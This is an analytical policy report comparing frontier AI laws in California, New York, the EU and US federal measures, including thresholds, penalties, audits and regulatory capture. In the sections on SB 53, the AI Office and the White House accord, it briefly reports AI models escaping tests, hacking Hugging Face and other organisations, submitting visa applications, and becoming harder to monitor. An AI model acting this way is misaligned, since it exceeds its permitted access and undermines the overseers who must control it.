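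| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30%, after harm or imminent threat | $1m per violation | $10m, then $30m | $1m, then $3m |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general; a new state office for registration |
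| Main exemptions | Conflicting federal contracts | Conflicting federal contracts; lawful federal activity | University research | University research; a state computing consortium; lawful federal activity |

The next table sorts the late changes to SB 53, as the Assembly committee listed them, and the amendments to the RAISE Act.

| | Who is bound | What is required | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
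| SB 53, September 2025 | Revenue line up from $100m to $500m; no power for the attorney general to adjust coverage | No audits from 2030; internal risk assessments stay confidential; some incidents count only if they cause harm; no whistleblower protection for contractors | Maximum penalty down from $10m to $1m; good-faith defence for false statements |
| RAISE Act, March 2026 | Revenue line in place of $100m in computing costs; no separate rule for distilled models | No ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Maximum penalties down by 90% |

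New York also gained from the exchange. The amended text from the New York State Senate creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write rules and consider further reporting requirements. Large developers must register with the office and pay its costs, which should protect it from budget cuts, much as polluters' fees protect the offices that issue permits under the Clean Air Act. The amendments also extended the law to companies that pass 10²⁶ operations but spend less than $100 million doing so. Companies with revenue above $500 million have all the duties, and the rest have only the lighter ones.

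### Which companies the thresholds cover

Suppose 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million. A large developer with $10 billion in revenue trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A start-up trains one with 2 × 10²⁶ operations for $200 million. Its revenue was $80 million last year and will be $600 million this year. A third company takes an open model that someone else trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and fine-tunes it with another 4 × 10²⁵ for $40 million.

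| | SB 1047 | RAISE Act as passed | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | All duties | All duties | All duties |
| Start-up | All duties | All duties | Light duties this year, all duties next year |
| Fine-tuning company | All duties | None | None |

A start-up that has trained a model above the threshold could go a year before the state can fine it for failing to report an incident. In both SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, the penalty for such failures applies only to large developers, a category that depends on revenue. A company that raised billions from investors and sold nothing could remain exempt from these fines indefinitely. A rich parent company could not avoid them by using a small subsidiary, because both laws add up the revenue of affiliated companies.

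The fine-tuning company does not count as a frontier developer because both laws define the term by the computing power a company has itself used. If its modified model caused an incident, the original developer might have to report it while knowing little about what happened. According to Hochul's approval memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), such a report could describe the limits of the developer's knowledge.

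### Threshold drift

These results also change over time. Suppose that each year, better methods halve the number of operations needed for a given capability, and the price of an operation also halves.

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations needed for the same capability | 3 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 0.75 × 10²⁶ |
| Cost of that model | $300m | $75m | $19m |
| Cost of 10²⁶ operations | $100m | $50m | $25m |

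By 2028 a company could build a model as capable as the original for $19 million without counting as a frontier developer under either state's law. A company well behind the leaders could cross the threshold for $25 million and would then have to comply. The biggest developers would remain covered as long as they kept training larger models, so the gap would mostly benefit the companies that follow them.

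SB 1047's coverage would have changed differently over time because a model had to meet both a computing threshold and a $100 million cost minimum. With computing this cheap, a model in 2028 would need 4 × 10²⁶ operations to cost $100 million. A state agency was to update the computing threshold every year, while the cost minimum was set in the statute and would have risen with inflation. SB 53's revenue threshold does not rise with inflation, so over time it will cover companies that are smaller in real terms.

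The Assembly committee knew that cheaper training could make the threshold obsolete, but the September amendments replaced the attorney general's power to adjust coverage with yearly advice from the Department of Technology, starting by January 2027. The legislature must pass a new law to act on that advice. New York's office will also recommend updates each year from 2028. As with the cap on sulphur dioxide, fixing the threshold in law protects it from a hostile agency but also prevents a helpful one from correcting it.

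### SB 53 in force

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and by early December the attorney general did not appear to have sought any penalty under it. Companies publish their frameworks and model reports, but incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from California's public records law. The first official figures on incidents, due from January 2027, will be anonymous totals.

SB 53 did not cover the incident that first tested it publicly, in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Wiener called the omission a mistake. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as an incident in itself only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer can also count, unless the deception happens in a test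 designed to provoke it. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act also covered a model acting on its own in a way that showed an increased risk of critical harm, so they would probably have required a report of the hack within 72 hours.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that in August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had opposed. The legislative session ended a week later, leaving hardly any time to act on the request in 2026.

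### Whether the cuts emptied the rules

*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that technology industry lobbying weakened SB 53 and removed provisions on safety and liability. The law's text supports much of this criticism. SB 53 sets no minimum safety standard. A developer writes its own framework and can loosen it later if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The maximum penalty of $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company subject to it.

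SB 1047's penalties were much larger than SB 53's, but they would have applied only after harm or an imminent threat. If a developer had failed to publish its safety plan, the attorney general could have asked a court to order publication but could not have sought a fine. Under SB 53, the state can seek a fine when a developer has a missing document, makes a misleading statement or breaks a commitment in its framework, even if nobody has been hurt. SB 53 also makes large developers publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model, whereas SB 1047 would have had developers send a statement of a model's risks to the attorney general without publishing it. SB 53 turned voluntary practices into legal duties, but companies largely define those duties themselves.

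The cuts removed more from the provisions on dangerous models than from any other part of the laws. Neither law now lets the state block the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk, and neither requires an independent audit. Required audits would also have given business to auditing companies, which might then have defended the laws.

### Whether a modest law led to stricter ones

The modest approach of SB 53 has spread quickly. Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York followed it closely, and Illinois has since enacted its own law on safety frameworks and incident reporting, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes.

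In New York, though, California's approach replaced a stricter bill that the legislature had already passed, which banned releasing models with unreasonable risks. Hochul asked for the change and might otherwise have vetoed the bill, as Newsom had done with SB 1047, so this does not prove that New York would have a stronger law without SB 53. New York did keep its 72-hour deadline and gained an office with rule-making powers, both of which go further than California's law.

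GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy while the technology is changing too fast for lawmakers to know which rules will work. Cuéllar, a co-author, helped lead the group that recommended this approach. The argument is reasonable, but the evidence has barely begun to come in, and the law's narrow definition of an incident excludes some of the most useful evidence.

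OpenAI's request is the best sign so far that a company might accept stricter rules after complying with modest ones. But the request followed an embarrassing accident, which may explain the change better than eight months of compliance does. The trade groups asked for further cuts even after Wiener had weakened SB 53, and other opponents have tried to get the federal government to override state laws altogether.

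## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers uses of AI as different as police facial recognition and safety software in lifts. One chapter regulates general-purpose models, including frontier models. In 2026 the EU delayed the Act's largest set of rules but left that chapter in force.

### From product safety to general-purpose models

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, based its 2021 draft on the EU's safety rules for products such as machinery and medical devices. The draft sorted AI systems by their intended use. It banned a few uses and set requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as ranking job applicants. A model that can translate, write code and answer medical questions has no single intended use, so it did not fit this scheme.

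The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, argued from 2021 that the law should cover general-purpose AI models. The Council, which represents national governments, and the elected Parliament amend and pass EU laws, and they added a chapter on these models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The Council agreed on its first version days after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The Parliament proposed stronger duties in June 2023.

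American developers wanted most duties to fall on the companies using their models. In 2022 OpenAI told EU officials that its GPT-3 model was not in itself high-risk, Time magazine reported the following year. The Parliament's text did not classify general-purpose models as high-risk, so OpenAI got what it wanted on that point. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for much the same thing, so it is hard to credit the result to any one company. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group critical of business lobbying, found that 84 of the 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023 were with industry.

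### The attempt to remove the model rules

In November 2023, when the negotiations were nearly finished, France, Germany and Italy came out against binding rules for the models themselves. They proposed that developers follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first, and that the law regulate only the uses of AI. Two European start-ups, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had lobbied for this position. Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, a shareholder who had been France's digital minister until 2022.

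The Parliament refused to drop the chapter, and it reached a deal with the governments on 8 December after three days of talks. The talks also covered police use of facial recognition, on which the governments wanted looser rules, so each side had something to trade.

The Council's voting rules also worked against the three governments. Blocking a law requires opposition from at least four countries that together have more than 35 per cent of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy had about 47 per cent of the population but needed a fourth country. Germany and Italy accepted the deal early in 2024, and in February all 27 governments approved it.

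The chapter that Mistral and Aleph Alpha had tried to remove stayed in the Act in a milder form. Developers could use a code of practice to show that they complied, and the Commission could not fine them until August 2026. Developers of open models were exempt from most of the paperwork unless their models posed a "systemic risk". The computing threshold for that category was higher than the amount Mistral was known to have used to train any model at the time. Weeks after the governments' vote, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which angered members of Parliament who had heard Mistral described as Europe's independent alternative to American companies.

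### Duties for models with systemic risk

Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with systemic risk, meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that these duties apply to any company that offers models in the EU, wherever it is based.

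The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. By this estimate, training a model with 100 billion parameters would take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations on 15 trillion tokens, just below the threshold, and 1.02 × 10²⁵ on 17 trillion, just above it.

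A developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing such a risk. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law, although the Parliament or the Council can veto the change. This flexibility gives the EU a better defence against policy drift than the American states have, though a Commission hostile to the rules could raise the threshold.

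The duties began in August 2025. Models on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply, so this grandfathering has an end date, unlike the exemption for old American power plants.

### The code of practice

The Act's duties are general, and the code of practice spells out how to meet them. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, appointed 13 independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting. About 1,000 companies, researchers and campaign groups could comment. Model developers also had their own workshops with the drafters, which Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl criticised as privileged access.

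The experts published three drafts of the code between November 2024 and March 2025. The first required developers to assess large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. The third moved it to a list of risks that developers only had to consider. The final code of July 2025 requires every signatory with a systemic-risk model to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Civil rights groups had helped defend the model chapter in 2023, but they lost on discrimination, while groups focused on catastrophic risk kept their main demands.

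The final code is stricter than California's SB 53 in some respects. It generally requires independent outside evaluation, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. Developers must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. But the public sees less than in California. Developers send their full safety frameworks and reports to the AI Office and have to publish only summaries, and only when doing so helps reduce risk.

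OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and objected to the copyright rules. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must still meet the Act's duties and show the AI Office how it does so.

### The digital omnibus

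In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on the high-risk rules and the duties for general-purpose models. The Commission publicly refused, but on 19 November it proposed a package of amendments, known as the digital omnibus, that would delay only some rules.

The Commission wanted the high-risk rules to start once technical standards were ready, with a final deadline in case they never were. The Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, according to the Council's notice (EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*). The table lists the main changes.

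| Subject | Before the omnibus | Commission's proposal | Law adopted in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | August 2026 | By 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | By 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2026 | February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |
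| AI training for staff | Companies must ensure sufficient knowledge | Governments encourage it | Companies must take steps to support it |
| Register of systems in high-risk fields that their makers judge not to be high-risk | Required | Abolished | Kept, with less information |
| AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent | No specific ban | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |
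| General-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, fines from August 2026 | No delay | No delay |

The law also removed machinery from the Act's direct scope. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the Commission will instead write AI requirements under the machinery regulation. The stated reason was to avoid overlapping rules, but machine makers no longer have to follow the Act's high-risk requirements.

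The omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk rules would have started. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the omnibus did not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models. It did weaken the duty to train staff, which had applied since February 2025, so another guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, goes too far in concluding that the EU rolled back nothing already in force.

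The main change for frontier developers was more supervision. The AI Office gained sole responsibility for supervising most AI systems built on a model from the developer's own corporate group, in addition to the models.

### How the AI Office has used its powers

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. But the office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

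The Act's enforcement powers took effect just after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face and Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had broken into three organisations during tests. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company blog post.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The requests went to dozens of companies (Boursorama, *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*, 2026) and also covered copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their additional duties. In September,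 a Commission spokesman said the EU could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the hacks, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In November the Commission was asking both companies how many incidents had occurred, whether they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

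By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It had not yet fined any developer or restricted any model.

The outcome of an investigation may depend on the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Both companies' incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers think the Act does not cover them. Stanciuc cites people familiar with the matter who think the companies could still have failed in their duty to assess risks. The Act's wording gives this view some support, because developers of systemic-risk models must assess risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. If the lawyers are right, the EU's rules have much the same gap as California's.

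### Why the EU delayed one part and kept the other

The official explanation for the delay is that the high-risk rules were not ready to apply. Companies can show that they meet these rules by following technical standards, but Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first relevant standard only in October 2026. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member governments had told the Commission which authority would be the contact point for enforcement. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites both problems as reasons why compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

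General-purpose models had no official standards either, and the Commission has not even requested any. But their developers could use the code of practice and answered to the AI Office, so neither problem delayed the developers' duties.

Missing standards explain the delay well, but worry about competitiveness better explains the special treatment of machinery and the weaker duty to train staff. Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, warned in a 2024 report that heavy regulation was holding back European technology companies, and the Council cited the report as background to the omnibus.

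The number and location of the companies also mattered. High-risk rules affect hospitals, banks, employers and manufacturers in every member state, so each government had local firms to protect. These companies already had trade associations to represent them, although Olson's theory predicts that such a large group will have trouble organising. The heaviest duties on AI models fall on a few developers, most of them American or Chinese. European governments had less reason to spare these developers, and many European companies buy their models and benefit from knowing more about what they are buying.

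American pressure explains the outcome less well, because the EU delayed rules that burden European companies rather than weakening the duties that fall mainly on American developers. Vice President JD Vance criticised European AI regulation in February 2025, and that spring the US government asked the Commission to drop the code of practice. This pressure may still have influenced the timing of the omnibus, and it could yet affect how willing the Commission is to fine an American company.

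Timing also protected the model duties. They had applied for more than three months when the Commission proposed the omnibus, and most leading developers had signed the code. The high-risk rules did not yet apply, so few companies had finished preparing and a delay could save many of them money.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the omnibus from the opposite direction to most safety groups. She thinks that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes and only delayed the requirements. If businesses share that view, they will have a reason to ask for another delay before December 2027.

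### Whether a broad law helped the frontier rules

The Act's breadth probably saved its rules on AI models in late 2023. The EU had worked on the law for more than two years, and many governments and members of Parliament wanted its other parts, so rejecting the model rules meant risking the whole law. A separate bill on frontier models would have needed the same majority in the Council, but France, Germany and Italy could have let it fail without losing anything they valued. This is a judgement, since nobody proposed such a bill.

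Leicht has argued that the alliance had drawbacks for safety advocates. They mainly wanted the rules for general-purpose models, but to rescue the Act they sided with a wider coalition whose demands were unpopular with industry and right-wing parties. He expected them to have trouble separating their contribution from the rest of the law, and thought the fight had left the French government hostile to safety efforts.

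The frontier rules have fared better since he wrote in December 2024 than that argument implied. Companies did ask the EU to pause the whole Act, so the unpopular parts put the model duties at risk. But legislators easily separated the two, and the high-risk rules may even have protected the model duties, since the Commission could offer businesses relief by delaying the high-risk rules. This protection depends on having other rules left to relax. A broad law also gives opponents more occasions to reopen it, and the next amendment may weaken the model duties too.

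The alliance has also produced some defenders of the frontier rules. In November 2026 The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three nonprofits that work on AI policy, joined two members of Parliament and several researchers in urging EU leaders to enforce the rules fully. They pointed out that the strictest duties rely on developers' own declarations, for example of how much computing power they have used, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

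Enforcement capacity may matter more than the breadth of the law. In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) surveyed 29 European AI experts in 2024 and found broad agreement that lasting AI regulation would depend more on enforcement than on technical detail or scope. Few of the experts came from industry, and many worried more about nearer-term harms than about human extinction. The omnibus gave the AI Office more systems to supervise, but the call for adequate staff and money is only in the omnibus's preamble, which does not bind the EU's budget.

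## US executive orders, safety institutes and voluntary commitments on AI

An executive order lets a US president direct federal agencies without a vote in Congress, and the next president can cancel it just as easily. In October 2023 President Joe Biden issued an order imposing the first binding federal duties on frontier AI developers. It lasted less than 15 months, until Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Several programmes started by Biden's officials continued after that. By late 2026 Trump was asking developers to commit voluntarily to some of what Biden's order had required.

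### What remained of Biden's order

Biden's executive order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Any company using more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how it protected the model's weights and the results of its safety tests. The order did not let the government block a model's release. In September 2024 the department proposed a regulation to collect these reports quarterly, but had not finished it when Trump took office.

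| Part of Biden's programme | What happened under Trump |
|---|---|
| Reports on large training runs and safety tests | Ended in January 2025 |
| AI Safety Institute, set up alongside the order | New name and mandate in June 2025 |
| Rules for agencies' own use of AI | Replacement in April 2025 that kept some protections |
| Pilot programme giving researchers computing power | Continued |
| Screening of orders for synthetic DNA | Trump ordered a revision in May 2025; officials missed the 90-day deadline |

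*Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) traces the rules for federal agencies' own use of AI back to December 2020, when the first Trump administration told agencies to list the AI systems they used. A 2024 Biden memorandum also required them to notify people affected by a system and to offer a right to opt out, human review and appeals. Its replacement in April 2025 kept the lists, appeals and human oversight but dropped the notice and opt-out requirements. Congress had put the lists into law in 2022, which may help explain why they lasted.

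California and New York later adopted the 10²⁶ threshold in their own laws, along with some duties to report to government. Biden's definition of a frontier model is therefore still in state law, although his order is no longer in force.

### The American and British institutes

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order. It put the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency that develops technical standards but does not regulate companies. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

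| | AI Safety Institute | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Develop safety standards and tests, and study AI risks | Test for "demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, assess foreign models, and resist burdensome foreign regulation |
| Powers | None over companies | None over companies |
| Budget | $10 million for 2024 | Up to $10 million for 2026 |
| Testing agreements | OpenAI and Anthropic, from August 2024 | Continued with both companies |

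Both versions of the institute had a small staff. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, but the testing continued. That year CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

Britain's institute changed less than the American one. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded it in 2023 with £100 million for its first phase, and it grew to more than 100 technical staff. Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech, and gave it a new team on criminal misuse. It kept its leaders and its research on loss of control. Unlike CAISI, it has no duty to promote national industry abroad. It has no statutory basis, so its survival under Labour depended on ministers finding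 it useful.

In the United States, voluntary testing of AI models survived the change of administration, but compulsory reporting did not. Developers supported the AI Safety Institute, which ran the testing. In October 2024 more than 60 companies and other organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, asked Congress to establish it permanently, though Congress did not. The new administration also valued testing because it let officials learn what American and Chinese models could do. The reporting requirement came from Biden's executive order, which the Republican platform had promised to repeal.

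In June 2026 Trump extended this approach with an order inviting developers to give security agencies early access to the models with the strongest cyber capabilities. The order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

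On 29 September 2026 Trump signed a safety agreement on "super intelligence", the administration's name for all AI, with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. The White House has since listed SpaceX, xAI's parent company, among the signatories. Shortly before the signing, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that models had reached outside systems during tests (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

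The companies agreed to four layers of oversight. They would monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether the models hacked other systems. An internal team would check that this monitoring worked, and so would an outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of each company's board would receive the reports and make sure the company fixed any problems.

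The text had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
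| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The companies have a deadline for hiring an auditor but not for finishing an audit. The last commitment is even weaker because it only requires a company to "aim" to hold the meeting, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The industry accord sets no penalty for companies that break their promises. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Vice President JD Vance presented it as a way to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Tom Wheeler, a former head of the federal communications regulator, objects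 that developers can still decide how much oversight they receive (Wheeler, 2026, *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*).

The government can still apply pressure. In October the State Department said that an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications. The task force that oversees the accord then told developers to report and correct such behaviour immediately (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). Its leaders warned that late notice and inadequate fixes would "not be tolerated". But the task force discussed no new laws or rules when it formally met that week, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). It has until mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology.

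Officials could also threaten a company's government contracts, or treat a broken public promise as deceptive. The Federal Trade Commission has used the second approach against companies that ignored their own privacy policies. That approach would be harder to use with AI safety commitments, because the companies write most of the standards themselves and can make them vague.

Biden had also sought voluntary promises, and in July 2023 seven companies agreed, among other things, to test their models' security before release (Crowell & Moring's *Private Sector Helps Lead the Way* (2023)). Others joined later. When researchers graded what 16 of the companies had disclosed, the average score for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. A company could have had good security without describing it, so the grades measure disclosure more than conduct. But a promise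 that nobody outside the company can check soon loses its political value.

Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the 2023 promises, did not sign the accord. Companies stopped paying attention to those promises without a president having to revoke them.

### Evidence of capture

Many critics of these arrangements say the industry has captured AI policy. Three studies offer evidence of this, though none shows that a captured agency changed a particular rule.

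Kevin Wei and three co-authors interviewed 17 AI policy experts for a 2024 paper on how companies influence regulation. The experts worried mainly that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that served some goals at the expense of others. The paper reports how many experts mentioned each channel of influence.

| Channel | Experts who raised it |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, or shaping which problems officials consider | 15 |
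| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Control of the information officials receive | 9 |
| Status, which makes officials defer to people they admire | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

This list of channels is useful for deciding where to look, but it does not measure how often each one works. The fact that 15 interviewees named agenda-setting does not show that it is more powerful than lobbying. The interviews also predate Trump's second term.

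If businesses control the information regulators receive by overwhelming them with technical evidence, their written comments to regulators should cite more of it than other people's comments do. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. The study used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, then sorted them by type.

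In public comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence overall, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. A small group of organisations made more than half of all self-citations. The researchers found little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry control what regulators know.

The study does not cover private meetings or the movement of staff between companies and government, and a company that can telephone an official has less need to write a well-referenced comment. A count of citations also does not show whose advice an agency followed. Tran and colleagues cite earlier research on federal rules in which well-funded commenters, particularly businesses, had disproportionate influence on the final text, so businesses might prevail even with fewer references.

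Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argued in 2025 that companies can use safety work, including model evaluations and techniques for making models behave as intended, to steer governments towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. A developer can point to its tests and say that a law would duplicate them. The accord fits this pattern. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start".

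Yew and Judge identify a way safety work can serve a company's political interests. They do not show that the work is insincere or technically useless, or that governments would have passed stricter laws without it. Safety research can also help regulation, as developers' voluntary frameworks did in California.

### Institutes and auditors that depend on developers

A government safety institute without legal powers can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, so it may hesitate to publish a harsh report if it wants access to the next model. In April 2024, Politico reported that most leading developers had not given Britain's institute the pre-release access Sunak had said they would.

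Both institutes have also hired from the industry. Paul Christiano, who led safety work at the American institute, and Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at the British one, had both worked at OpenAI. Such people may sympathise with former colleagues or hope to return to the private sector, but they may also have joined because they thought companies needed outside checks.

CAISI's new mandate moved towards the industry's interest, since the centre now opposes some foreign regulation of American companies. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, showing capture also requires evidence that companies sought the change and helped to cause it. Dependence on access makes capture easier, but does not prove that it has happened. Trump had campaigned against Biden's AI policy, which could explain the new mandate without any lobbying.

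Supporters of the institutes reply that without this access governments would have no expertise worth protecting. Developers hold the unreleased models, the versions without safeguards and the records of what went wrong. A regulator that refused to deal with them would depend on them more, because it would have only what they chose to publish. The flaws in ChatGPT Agent are a small example of what outside testers can find when a company cooperates.

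The reply gives a good reason to seek access, but not to leave that access voluntary. Bank examiners work closely with banks, but a bank cannot keep them out for writing an unwelcome report. The European Union's AI Office now has a similar power to require access from model developers.

Auditors have a more direct conflict of interest because the company they assess also pays them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who may audit a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts. A firm could help design a company's controls and then approve them, or agree to leave the largest risks out of its report. The objection is sound, although Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would gain from rules that favoured accredited assessors.

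Better rules can reduce this conflict. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this on factory pollution audits in Gujarat, India, in an experiment published in 2013. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

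The same changes would probably help less in AI, because a judgement about whether a model might escape human control is harder to recheck than a pollution reading. But developers could still pay into a common fund, and a public body could choose the auditors, whereas under the accord each company chooses its own.

### How long executive measures last

Executive measures are usually thought to be quicker to adopt than statutes but easier to revoke. Biden's reporting duty fits this pattern, since developers owed their first reports within 90 days and the duty ended with his presidency. California took two attempts to pass a frontier AI law, but neither a governor nor a president can cancel it alone. Trump's December 2025 order directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws but could not repeal them.

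Executive orders seem to last when both parties find them useful. Trump's 2020 order requiring agencies to list their AI systems outlasted his first term, and Bill Clinton's 1993 order requiring agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations is still in force, with amendments. By contrast, every Democratic president since Ronald Reagan has lifted Reagan's ban on aid to foreign groups that promote abortion, and every Republican has kept or restored it. Biden's order might have lasted longer if it had not become a campaign issue, although developers would still have had reason to oppose the reporting duty.

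Statutes can also fail quickly. Colorado passed a law in 2024 on AI systems that make important decisions about people, delayed it, and replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. Biden's order, by contrast, operated for a year. Officials may also fail to carry out duties that are written into law. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a review of 45 federal AI requirements, some from statutes and some from executive orders, that could verify the implementation of fewer than 40 per cent.

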